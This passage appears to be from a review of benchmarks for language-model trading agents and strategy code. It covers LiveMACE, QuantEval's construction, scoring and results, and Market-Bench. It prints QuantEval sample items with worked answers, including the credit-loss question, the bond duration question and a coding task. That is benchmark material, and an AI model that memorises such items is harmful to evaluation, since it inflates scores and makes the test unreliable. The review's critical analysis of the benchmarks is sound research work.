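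Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were just guessing by recalculating returns as if each agent had used its decisions from several days earlier. On Polymarket, the delay reduced returns by about 2 percent, so recent information seems to have helped. On stocks, a two-day delay barely changed returns, raising them by 0.03 percent. The agents cited the news more than anything else when explaining their decisions, but reading it promptly did not measurably improve their stock returns.

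The same model can also do well in one test and badly in another. GPT-5 came third of 21 on LiveTradeBench's stocks, fourth of six on AI-Trader's American stocks and last in Alpha Arena's first season. DeepSeek-V3.1 came 16th in the first of these and second in the other two. The test periods overlap, and two of the tests can be compared directly on October 10, 2025, when American stocks fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods. DeepSeek-V3.1 was among the worst performers in LiveTradeBench that day, but in AI-Trader it found the news, cut its technology stocks from about 99 to 70 percent of the portfolio and avoided much of the fall.

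One reason may be the software around the model, which determines what information the model receives, what is kept in memory and how its output becomes orders. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, tested this with Agent Market Arena, a live benchmark for stocks and cryptocurrencies. They combined four agent designs with five models and gave all of them the same checked information. The design explained more of the variation in results than the model did. But a design that always keeps half the account in cash will produce similar returns with almost any model, so the finding may reflect how much risk each design takes more than how good its decisions are. Either way, a ranking of models within one design may not hold in another.

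### LiveMACE: tool use, memory and rules

A month of trading produces detailed records of how an agent works, even if its returns are weak evidence of skill. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used live markets mainly to collect such records. From April 13 to May 13, 2026, five models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 American stocks with simulated money. Every four hours, an agent gathered information and could place orders. Each model ran in a basic version and in versions that each added one feature: a large collection of tools, a memory that lasted between rounds, a list of trading rules, or a team of specialized agents. Programs and other language models then scored the records.

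The tool scores had little to do with profit. Grok 4.20 had the lowest overall tool score, and only 67 percent of its tool calls were valid, compared with almost 100 percent for GPT-5.4. But it earned the highest return of the accounts with extra tools.

In the memory version, GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one lesson during the month. Gemini 3.1 Pro stored 93 lessons and made the poorest use of them. With memory, all five models lost less in their worst 5 percent of hours, but the effect on total returns ranged from a decrease of 6.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Max to an increase of 2.9 for Grok 4.20.

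Working as a team raised the returns of three models by 2.5 to 3.7 points and lowered Qwen3-Max's by 4.4. All four models that ran this version had larger drawdowns. GPT-5.4 was among the three that gained, even though it left nearly all the work to one member of its team. These results fit Agent Market Arena's finding that design matters. They also suggest that the best design depends on the model, but one month is too short to rule out luck.

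Zhao and colleagues' arguments for their process scores include that they are more stable than returns. During the month, pairs of models swapped places 19 to 29 times in the return rankings, depending on the version, and at most eight times in the process rankings. However, a judge with a fixed bias toward one style would also produce a stable ranking. The main judge for tool use was a Qwen model, and it gave Qwen3-Max the highest average score.

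The scores for following rules are more reliable, because a program checked the orders against fixed limits, such as a maximum leverage of 5 and a cap on how much an agent could put into one asset. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both earned about 5.7 percent in this version, but GPT-5.4's pass rate on the mandatory rules was 68 percent and DeepSeek's was 88 percent. GPT-5.4 often broke the cap on single assets because it miscalculated how large the position would be after the order went through.

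## January 2026: how QuantEval was built

Returns in live trading tests are too noisy to measure a model's skill. QuantEval, which Kang and colleagues first published on January 13, 2026, uses tasks with known answers, as earlier benchmarks did. It has 660 knowledge questions and 855 calculation problems, and it adds 60 tasks in which the model has to program a trading strategy.

Scoring the three abilities separately helps show at which step a model fails. In QuantEval, models failed most often at programming, since many open models produced no program that ran.

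### Three sample items

One knowledge question asks when the default of a trading partner causes a credit loss. In two of the four answer choices, a firm agrees to sell euros in a year at a price fixed today, and the euro then rises in one and falls in the other. In the other two, the firm has sold someone the right to buy euros from it. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, gives the principle behind the answer in *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology*: a default causes a loss if the contract has a positive value at that moment. Suppose the firm agreed to sell one million euros at $1.10 each and the euro falls to $1.00. The contract is now worth about $100,000 to the firm, which loses that amount if the buyer defaults. A firm that has sold someone the right to buy euros has already been paid and is owed nothing more, so the correct answer is the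 agreement to sell euros followed by a fall in the euro.

The sample calculation is about a bond that makes a single payment after ten years and has an effective annual yield of 10 percent. The model has to choose the value closest to the bond's modified duration, which measures how strongly its price reacts to interest rates. The options are 9, 10, 99 and 100 years. Jorion's *Financial Risk Manager Handbook* derives the modified duration of such a bond as the time to maturity divided by one plus the yield. This gives 10/1.10 = 9.09, so the answer is 9.

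Almost the same question is on a public forum for exam candidates. In *FRM Fun 23, Market Risk (guest submission)*, Harper argues that it is imprecise because an effective yield of 10 percent doesn't specify how often the interest compounds. The modified duration is 9.09 with annual compounding, 9.53 with half-yearly compounding and 10 with continuous compounding. Another participant replied that a yearly yield implies yearly compounding, which is the more natural reading, but Jorion also advises always stating the period. A model that answered 10 for Harper's reason would get no credit.

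The coding samples use VeighNa, an open-source trading program. One asks for a strategy based on the fractal dimension of prices, a measure of how jagged the price curve is. The strategy should buy when the dimension drops below a lower threshold, as a sign of a strengthening trend, and sell short when it rises above an upper one. The summary in Kang and colleagues' paper gives neither the thresholds nor the method for estimating the dimension, so two correct programs could make different trades. The rule as summarized would also buy during a steady fall in price, because that too has a low fractal dimension.

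### From source text to finished item

Kang and colleagues drew the knowledge questions from finance textbooks, academic papers, regulatory filings and glossaries. The calculation questions use prices, interest rates and economic data from public sources such as Yahoo Finance. The coding tasks are based on open-source strategies, code from academic work and templates that the experts wrote. Because the data is public, other researchers can rebuild the test without paying for a commercial data service.

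Seven experts, a mix of quantitative researchers and traders, helped build and evaluate QuantEval. Experts made 1,185 of the 1,575 items, and a chain of four AI agents made the other 390. A summarizer condensed the source, a problem extractor found something in it to ask about, a generator wrote the item, and a validator checked it. The items then went through automatic screening, followed by expert review. BacktestBench, by contrast, generates its tasks from strategy code.

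The researchers also varied the difficulty. Knowledge questions range from definitions to applied cases, and coding tasks include writing a program from scratch, completing a partial one and repairing a faulty one. The harder calculations combine several formulas, for example by estimating a stock's volatility and then using it to price an option. Suppose a $100 stock has daily returns with a standard deviation of 1.26 percent, which is 20 percent a year. If interest rates are close to zero, a one-year option to buy the stock at $100 costs about

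0.4 × stock price × annual volatility = 0.4 × $100 × 0.20 = $8

A model that forgets to annualize the volatility gets about 50 cents, even though its option formula is right.

A language model marks the answers to the first two parts. For open questions, it is instructed to accept answers whose meaning is "roughly consistent" with the reference, with no set numerical tolerance. Its marks agreed with those of experts on more than 95 percent of a random sample of 200 questions. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but a few wrong marks per hundred questions could reverse the order of two models that are a point or two apart.

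### Duplicates and leaks

To remove duplicates, Kang and colleagues first deleted questions with identical text. They then had a language model turn each question into a list of numbers, called a vector, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and the researchers treated any pair above 0.92 as near-duplicates. This catches questions that differ by only a few words, but it may miss questions that describe the same calculation very differently.

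To find duplicate coding tasks, the researchers removed comments and formatting from the programs and compared their syntax trees, which show how the operations in a program fit together. Comparing the text would be less useful, because a programmer can change every comment and line break without changing what the code does. The researchers discarded a task if its tree had a similarity above 0.85 to another task's tree. Two moving-average strategies, one over 20 days and one over 50, have nearly identical trees and would probably count as duplicates.

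Kang and colleagues ran a second set of checks to catch items that models might already have seen. They compared the wording, names and numbers in their questions with five public collections, including FinQA, TAT-QA and FinEval. They also searched public code repositories for programs with similar trees or signals. Experts rewrote or discarded the coding tasks that were too similar to existing programs.

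For strategy code, memorized programs are a bigger risk than memorized prices, because a model can copy an open-source strategy from its training data. The check for similar code therefore addresses the larger risk. The checks on the questions, however, covered only collections of test items, not the whole web, and the bond question shows how an item that closely resembles a public one can get through. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out overlap with the training data of commercial models.

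### Items written by models

The share of agent-generated items differs greatly between the three parts. To check the quality of these items, Kang and colleagues compared GPT-5's performance on them with its performance on expert-made items.

| Part | Expert-made items | Agent-made items | GPT-5, expert-made | GPT-5, agent-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 520 | 140 | 62.8% | 61.3% |
| Calculation | 655 | 200 | 55.6% | 53.9% |
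| Strategy code | 10 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The comparison is too imprecise to give much support to the researchers' conclusion that the two kinds of questions are of comparable quality. With so few agent-made questions, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 points for knowledge and 4.0 points for calculation, so the agent-made questions could be ten points harder or six points easier. The percentages are probably averages of several runs, because 53.9 percent of 200 questions is not a whole number, but repeating the same questions removes only part of this error.

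The coding figures are labelled "Sharpe ratio" but are presumably average errors in that ratio. The paper reports their difference as 0.003 instead of 0.03, and ten expert-made tasks are too few for a useful comparison anyway. Similar difficulty is also weak evidence of quality, because questions with wrong reference answers can be just as hard for a model as good ones.

For 50 of the 60 coding tasks, experts therefore probably checked the "expert reference" rather than writing it. Checking is less work than writing, and a reviewer can easily miss that a strategy trades a day late if it runs without errors. The researchers say they included only 60 coding tasks because expert validation is expensive.

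The way the items were written also raises a question of fairness between models. The January version of the paper names one of the tested models among those that helped write the items, while the revision of October 14, 2026 mentions only drafting with help from GPT-4o. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) investigates whether a test set favors the model that generated it, and measures this bias relative to other models. *Silencer* (2025) also studies models on tests they generated themselves, and finds that some models score worse than they should on generated tests. It is therefore hard to guess whether helping to write QuantEval's items would raise or lower a model's score.

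The split between expert-made and agent-made items would make it possible to measure the effect:

self-bias = (writer's score on agent-made items − writer's score on expert-made items) − (the same difference, averaged over the other models)

Suppose the model that drafted the questions scores 64 percent on the agent-made ones and 60 on the expert-made ones, while the other models average 55 on both. The drafting model then has a four-point advantage on its own questions. Subtracting the other models' difference, here zero, accounts for the possibility that the agent-made questions are easier. Kang and colleagues report the split only for GPT-5, so their comparison can't show such an advantage. Experts made about four fifths of the questions in the first two parts, so four extra points on the agent-made ones would add less than one point to the overall score. In strategy coding, such an advantage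 would affect five tasks out of six.

### The simulated market

All generated strategies trade the same 15 assets on daily data from January 1, 2010 to January 1, 2025. Five are exchange-traded funds covering large American companies, the Nasdaq-100, small companies, long-term government bonds and gold. The other ten are shares of Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia, Tesla, JPMorgan, ExxonMobil and UnitedHealth.

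A strategy that generates an order on Monday evening to put a fifth of a $100,000 account into Nvidia buys $20,000 worth at Tuesday's opening price and pays $6 in commission and slippage. Strategies may also sell short. Besides the leverage limit of 2, Kang and colleagues cap each asset at 20 percent of the account and each day's turnover at 100 percent. A correct trading rule can still break these limits. Switching an asset from 20 percent long to 20 percent short means trading 40 percent of the account, so switching three assets on one day brings turnover to 120 percent.

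A program fails if it does not compile or stops with an error, lacks the classes or functions that the test environment expects, calls forbidden parts of the software, uses future information, or breaks any of the risk limits. All failures get the same mark, even if a strategy exceeds a limit only once in 15 years.

The published settings don't specify whether the limits apply only to new orders or also when price changes push existing positions over a limit. Suppose an account with $100 of its own money holds $200 in stocks and the stocks fall 5 percent. The positions are now worth $190 and the account's own money is down to $90, so leverage has risen from 2 to 2.11 without any trade. A program that expects 15 prices from the first day may crash because some are missing. Tesla went public in June 2010 and Meta in May 2012, and the simulation fills gaps by repeating the last price for at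 most three days.

The printed coding samples don't match this configuration. They specify futures trading and one-minute prices, and one requires comments in Chinese, although the researchers describe the benchmark as English-only. GPT-5's sample program turned $1 million into about $3 million with one trade on January 2, 2020. Its turnover was 373 times the account, far beyond the limit, and its commission works out at 0.3 basis points instead of 2. The samples also annualize returns differently, multiplying the day's return by 240 for GPT-5 and by 365 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They probably come from an earlier setup, so the configuration file is the better guide for reproducing the scores.

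The choice of stocks is more clearly biased. Someone picking ten American companies in 2010 is unlikely to have chosen Nvidia, Tesla and Meta, two of which had not yet gone public. A strategy that mostly holds these stocks will show an excellent return, but that return is worthless as evidence of profit. The bias matters much less for a fidelity score, since the reference trades the same stocks, but some of it remains. If a program holds 15 percent of the account in a stock where the reference holds 20 percent, its annual return is off by about 2 percentage points when the stock gains 40 percent a year, but by only a quarter of a point when it gains 5 percent.

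### Closeness to the reference

QuantEval scores strategy coding with five metrics. The executable rate is the share of the 60 programs that avoid all five kinds of failure. The other four metrics are the mean absolute errors in annualized return, maximum drawdown, Sharpe ratio and return-to-drawdown ratio. The table shows the metrics for three invented programs meant to implement the same strategy.

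| | Annualized return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio | Return-to-drawdown ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8% | 16% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Program A | 4% | 8% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Program B | 14% | 14% | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Program C | 2% | 18% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| MAE of the three | 5.3 points | 4.0 points | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Program A trades on the right days but with positions half the correct size. This halves the return and the drawdown but barely changes the two ratios, so a developer who sees errors only in the first two columns should check position sizes first. With only one of the four measures, the developer would struggle to tell this error from a mistake in the trading rule.

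Programs are scored on how closely their results match the reference, rather than on profit. Program B therefore loses marks for having a higher return, a smaller drawdown and a better Sharpe ratio than the reference. Its errors on these three measures are exactly as large as those of Program C, which barely makes money.

The harder problem is that several programs can correctly implement the same description. *Position* (2026) criticizes coding benchmarks for grading solutions by their closeness to a single reference. It cites a study of software repairs that a benchmark had accepted, in which 29.6 percent behaved differently from the reference repair when run, but only 7.8 percent failed the developers' own tests. A difference in behavior is therefore not always a mistake. The same problem arises when a trading task omits a threshold or a position size, because the model must choose a value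 and loses marks if its choice differs from the reference.

The critique recommends testing for properties that every correct solution should have. For example, multiplying all of a stock's past prices by ten should not change the days on which a moving-average strategy buys it. Such a test needs no reference, and it accepts any sensible way of filling the gaps in a description. It would not catch a program that implements the wrong moving average, so it works better alongside the comparison with a reference than in place of it.

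Results can also be close for no good reason. Suppose the reference and a generated program each hold the same asset on 70 percent of days, pick those days independently and have no skill in timing. Over 15 years, the difference between their Sharpe ratios has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.3 / 15) = 0.2

and an average size of 0.16. That is about as close as GPT-5's programs came to their references, if 0.17 and 0.20 are indeed average errors. For strategies that are always either long or short, two unrelated programs would differ by about 0.29 on average, so an error of 0.2 is slightly better evidence there. A comparison of the trades themselves, like MintEval's, would tell a faithful program from a lucky one.

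## What QuantEval found, and how much its scores can bear

Kang and colleagues tested 13 models, querying the three proprietary ones between September and December 2025. The October 2026 revision covers the same 13, and there appear to be no published QuantEval scores for newer models, so the results only show how models performed in late 2025.

In the table, CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A number such as 14B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The "R1-Distill" models are small models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its large model R1. All figures are percentages.

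| Model | Knowledge, with CoT | Knowledge, without | Calculation, with CoT | Calculation, without | Executable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 91.75 | – | 89.05 | – | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 55.0 | 33.8 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 66.7 | 38.0 | 23.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.9 | 78.2 | 35.4 | 33.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.5 | 65.5 | 33.9 | 29.2 | 0 |
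| Qwen3-4B | 64.4 | 69.0 | 27.7 | 33.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.5 | 44.5 | 40.5 | 36.5 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 52.7 | 48.1 | 44.0 | 40.8 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 66.7 | 63.2 | 29.2 | 32.3 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.6 | 41.4 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.5 | 49.4 | 21.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.2 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 0 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 50.3 | 46.0 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 0 |

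Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within a point of the experts on knowledge when it answered directly. Even GPT-5 was 34 points behind them on calculation. Nine of the ten open models produced no strategy program that ran.

The human baseline comes from four experts who each took the whole test. They scored between 90.5 and 93.0 percent on knowledge and between 87.9 and 90.1 percent on calculation. Kang and colleagues say one group of seven experts both built and evaluated the benchmark, so some of the four may have seen questions beforehand. That would make the baseline somewhat too high.

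### Small models ahead of their larger relatives

Some of the knowledge scores are hard to believe. Qwen3-4B beat Qwen3-30B by 16 points, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 14 points lower than a model trained on its answers. Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word, so it is in some ways a smaller model than its name suggests, but this can't explain DeepSeek-R1's low score.

A likelier explanation is that the models did not all answer the same questions. The knowledge part has 660 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 660 gives Claude's 86.0 percent (567 gives 85.9 and 568 gives 86.1). But for nine of the models, 17 of the 18 knowledge scores are possible with a set of 87 questions (79 correct answers, for example, give 90.8 percent). Only one or two of the 18 would be expected to fit by chance. Only one of the eight scores for the other four models (Qwen3-30B,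 DeepSeek-R1, the smallest R1-Distill model and DianJin-R1-7B) fits.

The calculation scores divide the models into the same two groups. Of the 18 scores for the first nine models, 11 could come from a 65-question test, but none of the eight scores for the other four models could.

The smaller set also seems to have been easier. GPT-5 scored 83.9 percent on knowledge in the main results, but it averaged 62.5 percent over all 660 questions in the comparison of expert-made and agent-made questions. If 62.5 percent is its score on the full set, GPT-5 leads DeepSeek-R1 (52.7), Qwen3-30B (48.5) and the smallest R1-Distill model (37.2), which is roughly the order one would expect. GPT-5 would also trail the experts by 29 points instead of 8.

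This is an inference from rounded percentages, and averaging over several runs could produce some of the misfits. Kang and colleagues say they are releasing the questions and evaluation scripts, so rerunning one or two models could confirm or refute the inference.

The number of questions also determines how precise a score is. For a share p of correct answers to n questions,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

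The standard error of Claude's 86.0 percent score is 1.4 points with 660 questions and 3.7 points with 87. The 95 percent confidence interval is 83 to 89 percent with 660 questions and 79 to 93 percent with 87. The wider interval includes the experts' score.

### When chain of thought helped

Chain of thought raised GPT-5's calculation score by 21.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 15.0, but the other eleven models gained an average of only half a point. Writing down intermediate results can help with a calculation that has several steps, but the model still has to get each result right, and the weaker models often didn't.

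On knowledge questions, chain of thought raised seven scores, lowered four and left two unchanged. The largest gain was 9.2 points, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the largest loss was 6.9 points, for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Claude lost 4.8 points, but that is only about four of the 87 questions. Kang and colleagues attribute the losses to unsupported assumptions that models make while reasoning.

GPT-5's large gain with chain of thought may be partly an artifact, because the scores with and without it may come from different sets of questions. The score without chain of thought, 33.8 percent, corresponds to 22 correct answers out of 65. No number of correct answers out of 65 gives the score with chain of thought, but that score is close to 55.2 percent, GPT-5's average over all 855 questions in the comparison of expert-made and agent-made ones.

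It is also unclear what "without chain of thought" means for GPT-5. OpenAI lists four levels of reasoning effort, from minimal to high, and none of them turns reasoning off, so a prompt that asks for a direct answer may only hide the reasoning. Kang and colleagues report that they ran every model at temperature 0 and top-p 1.0, two settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. According to a user's test in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, the chat variant of GPT-5 accepts both settings but has no reasoning-effort setting. If Kang and colleagues used that variant, the large gain would make more sense, and 55.0 percent would probably understate what the full GPT-5 could do.

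The reported settings can't be exactly right for Claude Sonnet 4.5 either, because Anthropic tells developers that the model returns an error if they set both temperature and top_p. This probably didn't affect Claude's score, since top_p makes almost no difference at temperature 0.

### What the models got wrong

Most errors on knowledge questions came from confusing related concepts. On the question about a trading partner's default, Qwen3-8B reversed the rule, answering as if a firm loses money when the contract has moved against it. Qwen3-4B stated the correct rule and then chose an answer that contradicts it.

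A correct answer doesn't guarantee sensible reasoning. Qwen3-14B got the same question right, but its explanation includes a sentence about the location of the Gulf of California. R1-Distill-Llama-8B began its answer to the bond question by writing that it had to find evidence of an "intimate relationship", then correctly calculated the duration as 9.09. Both answers earned full marks because only the final answer is marked.

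On calculation questions, models often used the right formula but made arithmetic errors, mixed up units or matched their result to the wrong option. Such mistakes are easier to fix than missing knowledge. The same models could avoid many of the arithmetic errors by running Python code, so their calculation scores probably understate what they could do with that tool.

In strategy coding, the most common problems were calls to functions that the trading software doesn't have, crashes, missing trading limits, and plausible programs whose results differed from the reference. Open models usually failed before their programs ran.

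### Five programs against 32

The error measures leave out failed programs, so the table also gives the number that ran. Errors in return and drawdown are in percentage points.

| | Programs that ran, of 60 | Return error | Drawdown error | Sharpe ratio error | Return-to-drawdown error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60 | 1.52 | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 7.48 | 9.35 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
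| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 9.86 | 12.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 12.31 | 14.82 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5 | 2.71 | 20.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Qwen3-30B had the lowest return error by a wide margin, but it managed only five programs, presumably for some of the easiest tasks. GPT-5's average includes 27 more. A fair comparison would use GPT-5's error on the same five tasks, which may well be below 2.71. Qwen3-30B also had the largest drawdown error.

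Another way to compare the models is to charge each failed program a fixed error:

overall error = (programs that ran × their average error + failed programs × charge) / 60

A charge of 10 points would be right if a failed program means no trading and the reference strategy earned 10 percent a year.

| | Charge of 5 points | Charge of 10 points | Charge of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 18.0 |
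| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.8 | 9.4 | 27.7 |

Qwen3-30B leads if the penalty for a failure is small. GPT-5 overtakes it at a penalty of about 8 points, Claude overtakes GPT-5 at about 21, and Qwen3-30B comes last if the penalty is large. The right penalty depends on the user. A programmer who sees a crash can ask for another attempt, so a failure does her little harm, but she may not notice a program that runs and trades the wrong amounts. GPT-5's lower errors may therefore matter more to her than the seven extra programs that Claude got to run.

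Those seven programs are weak evidence of a difference anyway, because the set has only 60 coding tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the executable rate is 52 to 76 percent for Claude and Gemini, 41 to 65 percent for GPT-5, and 4 to 18 percent for Qwen3-30B. Even a model with no successes could have a true rate of up to 6 percent. The gap between the proprietary and the open models is therefore real for this test, but the order of the three proprietary models isn't established. Because there are so few coding tasks, Kang and colleagues advise against ranking models on small differences in error.

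The experts' errors give a noise floor, the error that remains even when a competent person writes the program. Their Sharpe ratios missed the reference by 0.07 on average, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the proprietary models are not meaningful. The return errors of GPT-5 and Gemini are well above the noise floor, at about five and eight times the experts' error.

Gemini also had the largest return error of the three proprietary models but the smallest Sharpe ratio error. Wrong position sizes would produce this pattern but would barely change the return-to-drawdown ratio. Gemini's error on that ratio was also the largest of the three, so position sizes are at most part of the problem.

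### Finance or familiarity with the software

A model can interpret a trading rule correctly and still fail because its program isn't in the form the test environment requires. Two experiments by Kang and colleagues show how much this matters. When they asked GPT-5 for code only, without chain of thought, 2.5 percent of its programs ran. The figure was 51.7 percent with chain of thought and 78.3 percent with a template in the prompt. For Claude, chain of thought raised the rate from 4.2 to 63.3 percent.

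The model and the trading tasks were the same throughout, so the executable rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. The template removed many of GPT-5's failures, which suggests that knowing the software was a large part of the difficulty. But about one program in five still didn't run, and the results of those that did still differed from the references.

Results with other software support this. On *QuantCode-Bench*, where models write for the Backtrader library, 91.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs completed a backtest. The figure was 42.2 percent for Qwen3-14B, 31.8 for Qwen3-8B and 24.6 for Qwen3-4B, all of which scored zero on QuantEval. The tasks also differ, and QuantEval fails programs that break a risk limit, so the software accounts for only part of the gap. But a zero on QuantEval doesn't mean that a model can't program a trading strategy.

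Kang and colleagues acknowledge that using a single framework may confuse financial reasoning with knowledge of the software, and that the coding results depend on the structure of the prompt. This confusion is less of a flaw for a trading firm than for a researcher. Many firms use their own software, which no model has seen in training, so a model that can't handle an unfamiliar interface will be of little use to them. But a firm would also supply documentation and let the model correct its errors, so the result with a template is probably closer to what the firm would see.

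### Coding figures that don't fit together

In the January version of the paper, the executable rates were 63.3 percent for Claude and Gemini and 51.7 percent for GPT-5. In the October version, they were 65.0 percent for Claude and Gemini and 53.3 percent for GPT-5, which is one more executable program for each model. All the error figures for the three models also fell slightly.

One extra program can't explain the changes in Claude's results. In January, its 38 programs had an average return error of 10.14 points, for a total of 385.3. In October, 39 programs had an average of 9.86, for a total of 384.5. Since an error can't be negative, adding a program can't lower the total, so at least some of the other programs or their results must have changed too. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion, but anyone who quotes these scores should name the version.

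Kang and colleagues also repeated the tests three times, with some randomness in the models' answers, to show that the scores are stable. On knowledge and calculation, no score moved by more than about a point. But the changes were nearly identical for all three models on both parts, with the second run 0.5 or 0.6 points below the first and the third 0.3 or 0.4 points above the first. Independent runs would rarely behave like this, so the experiment provides little reassurance about random variation. For strategy coding, the first run's executable rates match those in the January version, and the third run's match those in the October version.

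GPT-5's sample program tripled its account in a one-day backtest, for a printed annualized return of 48,826.94 percent. That figure uses an annualization factor of 240. With the benchmark's stated factor of 252, it would be about 51,268 percent. Neither number is meaningful, because no strategy can repeat such a day all year, and the task required a three-year backtest.

This program can't be part of GPT-5's published score. A single error of that size would add more than 1,500 points to the average over 32 programs, and the reported average is 7.48. The example therefore doesn't invalidate the results, but it doesn't show how Kang and colleagues obtained them.

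The example program from Gemini 2.5 Pro trades on MACD and RSI, two common indicators of price trends, but neither appears in the two task summaries printed with the examples. One summary specifies the fractal dimension, and the other specifies Bollinger Bands and two other indicators. If the program was meant for either task, it implements the wrong strategy.

### Training a small model for the test

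Kang and colleagues also tried to improve DianJin-R1-7B, a small model that its developers had already trained for finance. They first trained it to imitate about 57,000 worked examples from three open financial datasets, plus 7,000 that they made with QuantEval's own method. They then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and learns from its better answers:

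advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, that answer has an advantage of 1.7 and the others have −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The model received rewards for correct answers and for using the required format.

| DianJin-R1-7B | Knowledge | Calculation | Sharpe ratio error |
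|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 42.8% | – |
| After a quarter of the examples | 51.2% | 44.5% | 1.25 |
| After half of the examples | 52.4% | 46.2% | 1.02 |
| After all examples | 53.2% | 47.8% | 0.85 |
| After reinforcement learning | 52.2% | 48.4% | 0.72 |

Training on examples to imitate raised the calculation score by 5 points, and the score rose steadily with more data, which suggests that the gain is real. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test format, since 7,000 examples copied it from QuantEval. Reinforcement learning led to about five more correct calculations and seven fewer correct knowledge answers. Kang and colleagues see this as a trade-off between calculating and remembering facts, but the changes are too small to interpret.

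The coding result is less impressive than it looks. None of the model's programs ran before training, so any error figure is progress. But Kang and colleagues don't report what share of the trained versions' programs ran, so the average error could cover two programs or fifty. That average, 0.72, is also more than twice the 0.29 expected from unrelated programs that are always either long or short, so the trained model was still far from implementing the requested strategies.

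### FinanceIQ, FinEval and Finova

The same training had a much larger effect on scores in two Chinese exam collections. Kang and colleagues compared QuantEval with both collections and with Finova, a financial test from Ant Group. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | DianJin-R1-7B | DianJin-R1-7B after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceIQ | 57.4 | 62.3 | 77.9 |
| FinEval | 52.6 | 58.7 | 72.7 |
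| Finova | 30.6 | 41.9 | 45.5 |
| QuantEval knowledge | 38.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| QuantEval calculation | 30.9 | 42.8 | 48.4 |

Training added 15.6 points on FinanceIQ and 14.0 on FinEval, but only 1.9 on QuantEval's knowledge questions and 5.6 on its calculations. Kang and colleagues conclude that skill at standard financial questions doesn't carry over directly to multi-step calculation and strategy development. The figures fit the claim about calculation but don't support the one about strategy development, because the comparison leaves out the coding tasks.

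The comparison also covers only small models, most of them versions of DianJin. The training examples may have resembled the Chinese exams more than they resembled QuantEval, whose questions are in English. In that case, the larger gains on FinanceIQ and FinEval would reflect practice on a familiar type of question, much like the gains small models made on CFLUE after training on its exam questions. The comparison would need models from other developers, with different training data, to show whether QuantEval measures a different ability or is just an unfamiliar kind of exam.

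## December 2025 to September 2026: other tests of strategy code

QuantEval has only 60 coding tasks and does not let a model correct a program that crashes. Other groups built larger tests, or let the model try again after an error. Unlike the research-project tests of the same year, none of these tests scores profit. They all check whether a program follows a given description, but their methods differ, so a program that passes one check can fail another.

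### Market-Bench: distance from a reference

Srivastava, Jung and Mateega (2025), in *MARKET-BENCH*, gave 13 models descriptions of three strategies and had them write a complete backtesting program for each. The first strategy buys and sells Microsoft shares at fixed times. The second trades Coca-Cola against Pepsi. It computes a spread from the two share prices and measures how unusual the spread is:

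z-score = (current spread − average recent spread) / standard deviation of recent spreads

When the z-score is far from zero, the strategy buys the stock that looks cheap and sells the one that looks expensive, then closes both positions when the spread returns to normal. The third strategy hedges a portfolio of Microsoft options. If the portfolio's delta is 1,000, a small move in Microsoft's stock price changes the portfolio's value about as much as it would change the value of 1,000 shares. The strategy sells a fraction of that many shares at regular intervals.

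All three programs must track the shares they have already taken from the market. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at $400.00 and another 100 at $400.05, and the program buys 60. A second order for 60 gets the remaining 40 at the lower price and 20 at the higher one. A program that doesn't record its first purchase pays $1 too little on the second, and such errors add up.

Each strategy has five rounds with different data and settings, and a model gets up to three independent attempts per round. The score is the average distance between the figures from the model's program, such as profit and drawdown, and those from a reference program. If no attempt runs, the model gets the score of a program that repeats the starting values throughout. This keeps failed programs in the average, unlike in QuantEval, but it leads to some odd rankings. The table shows six models on the Coca-Cola and Pepsi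 strategy.

| Model | Rounds with a program that ran, of 5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 107 |
| Nova Premier | 0 | 133 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 | 137 |
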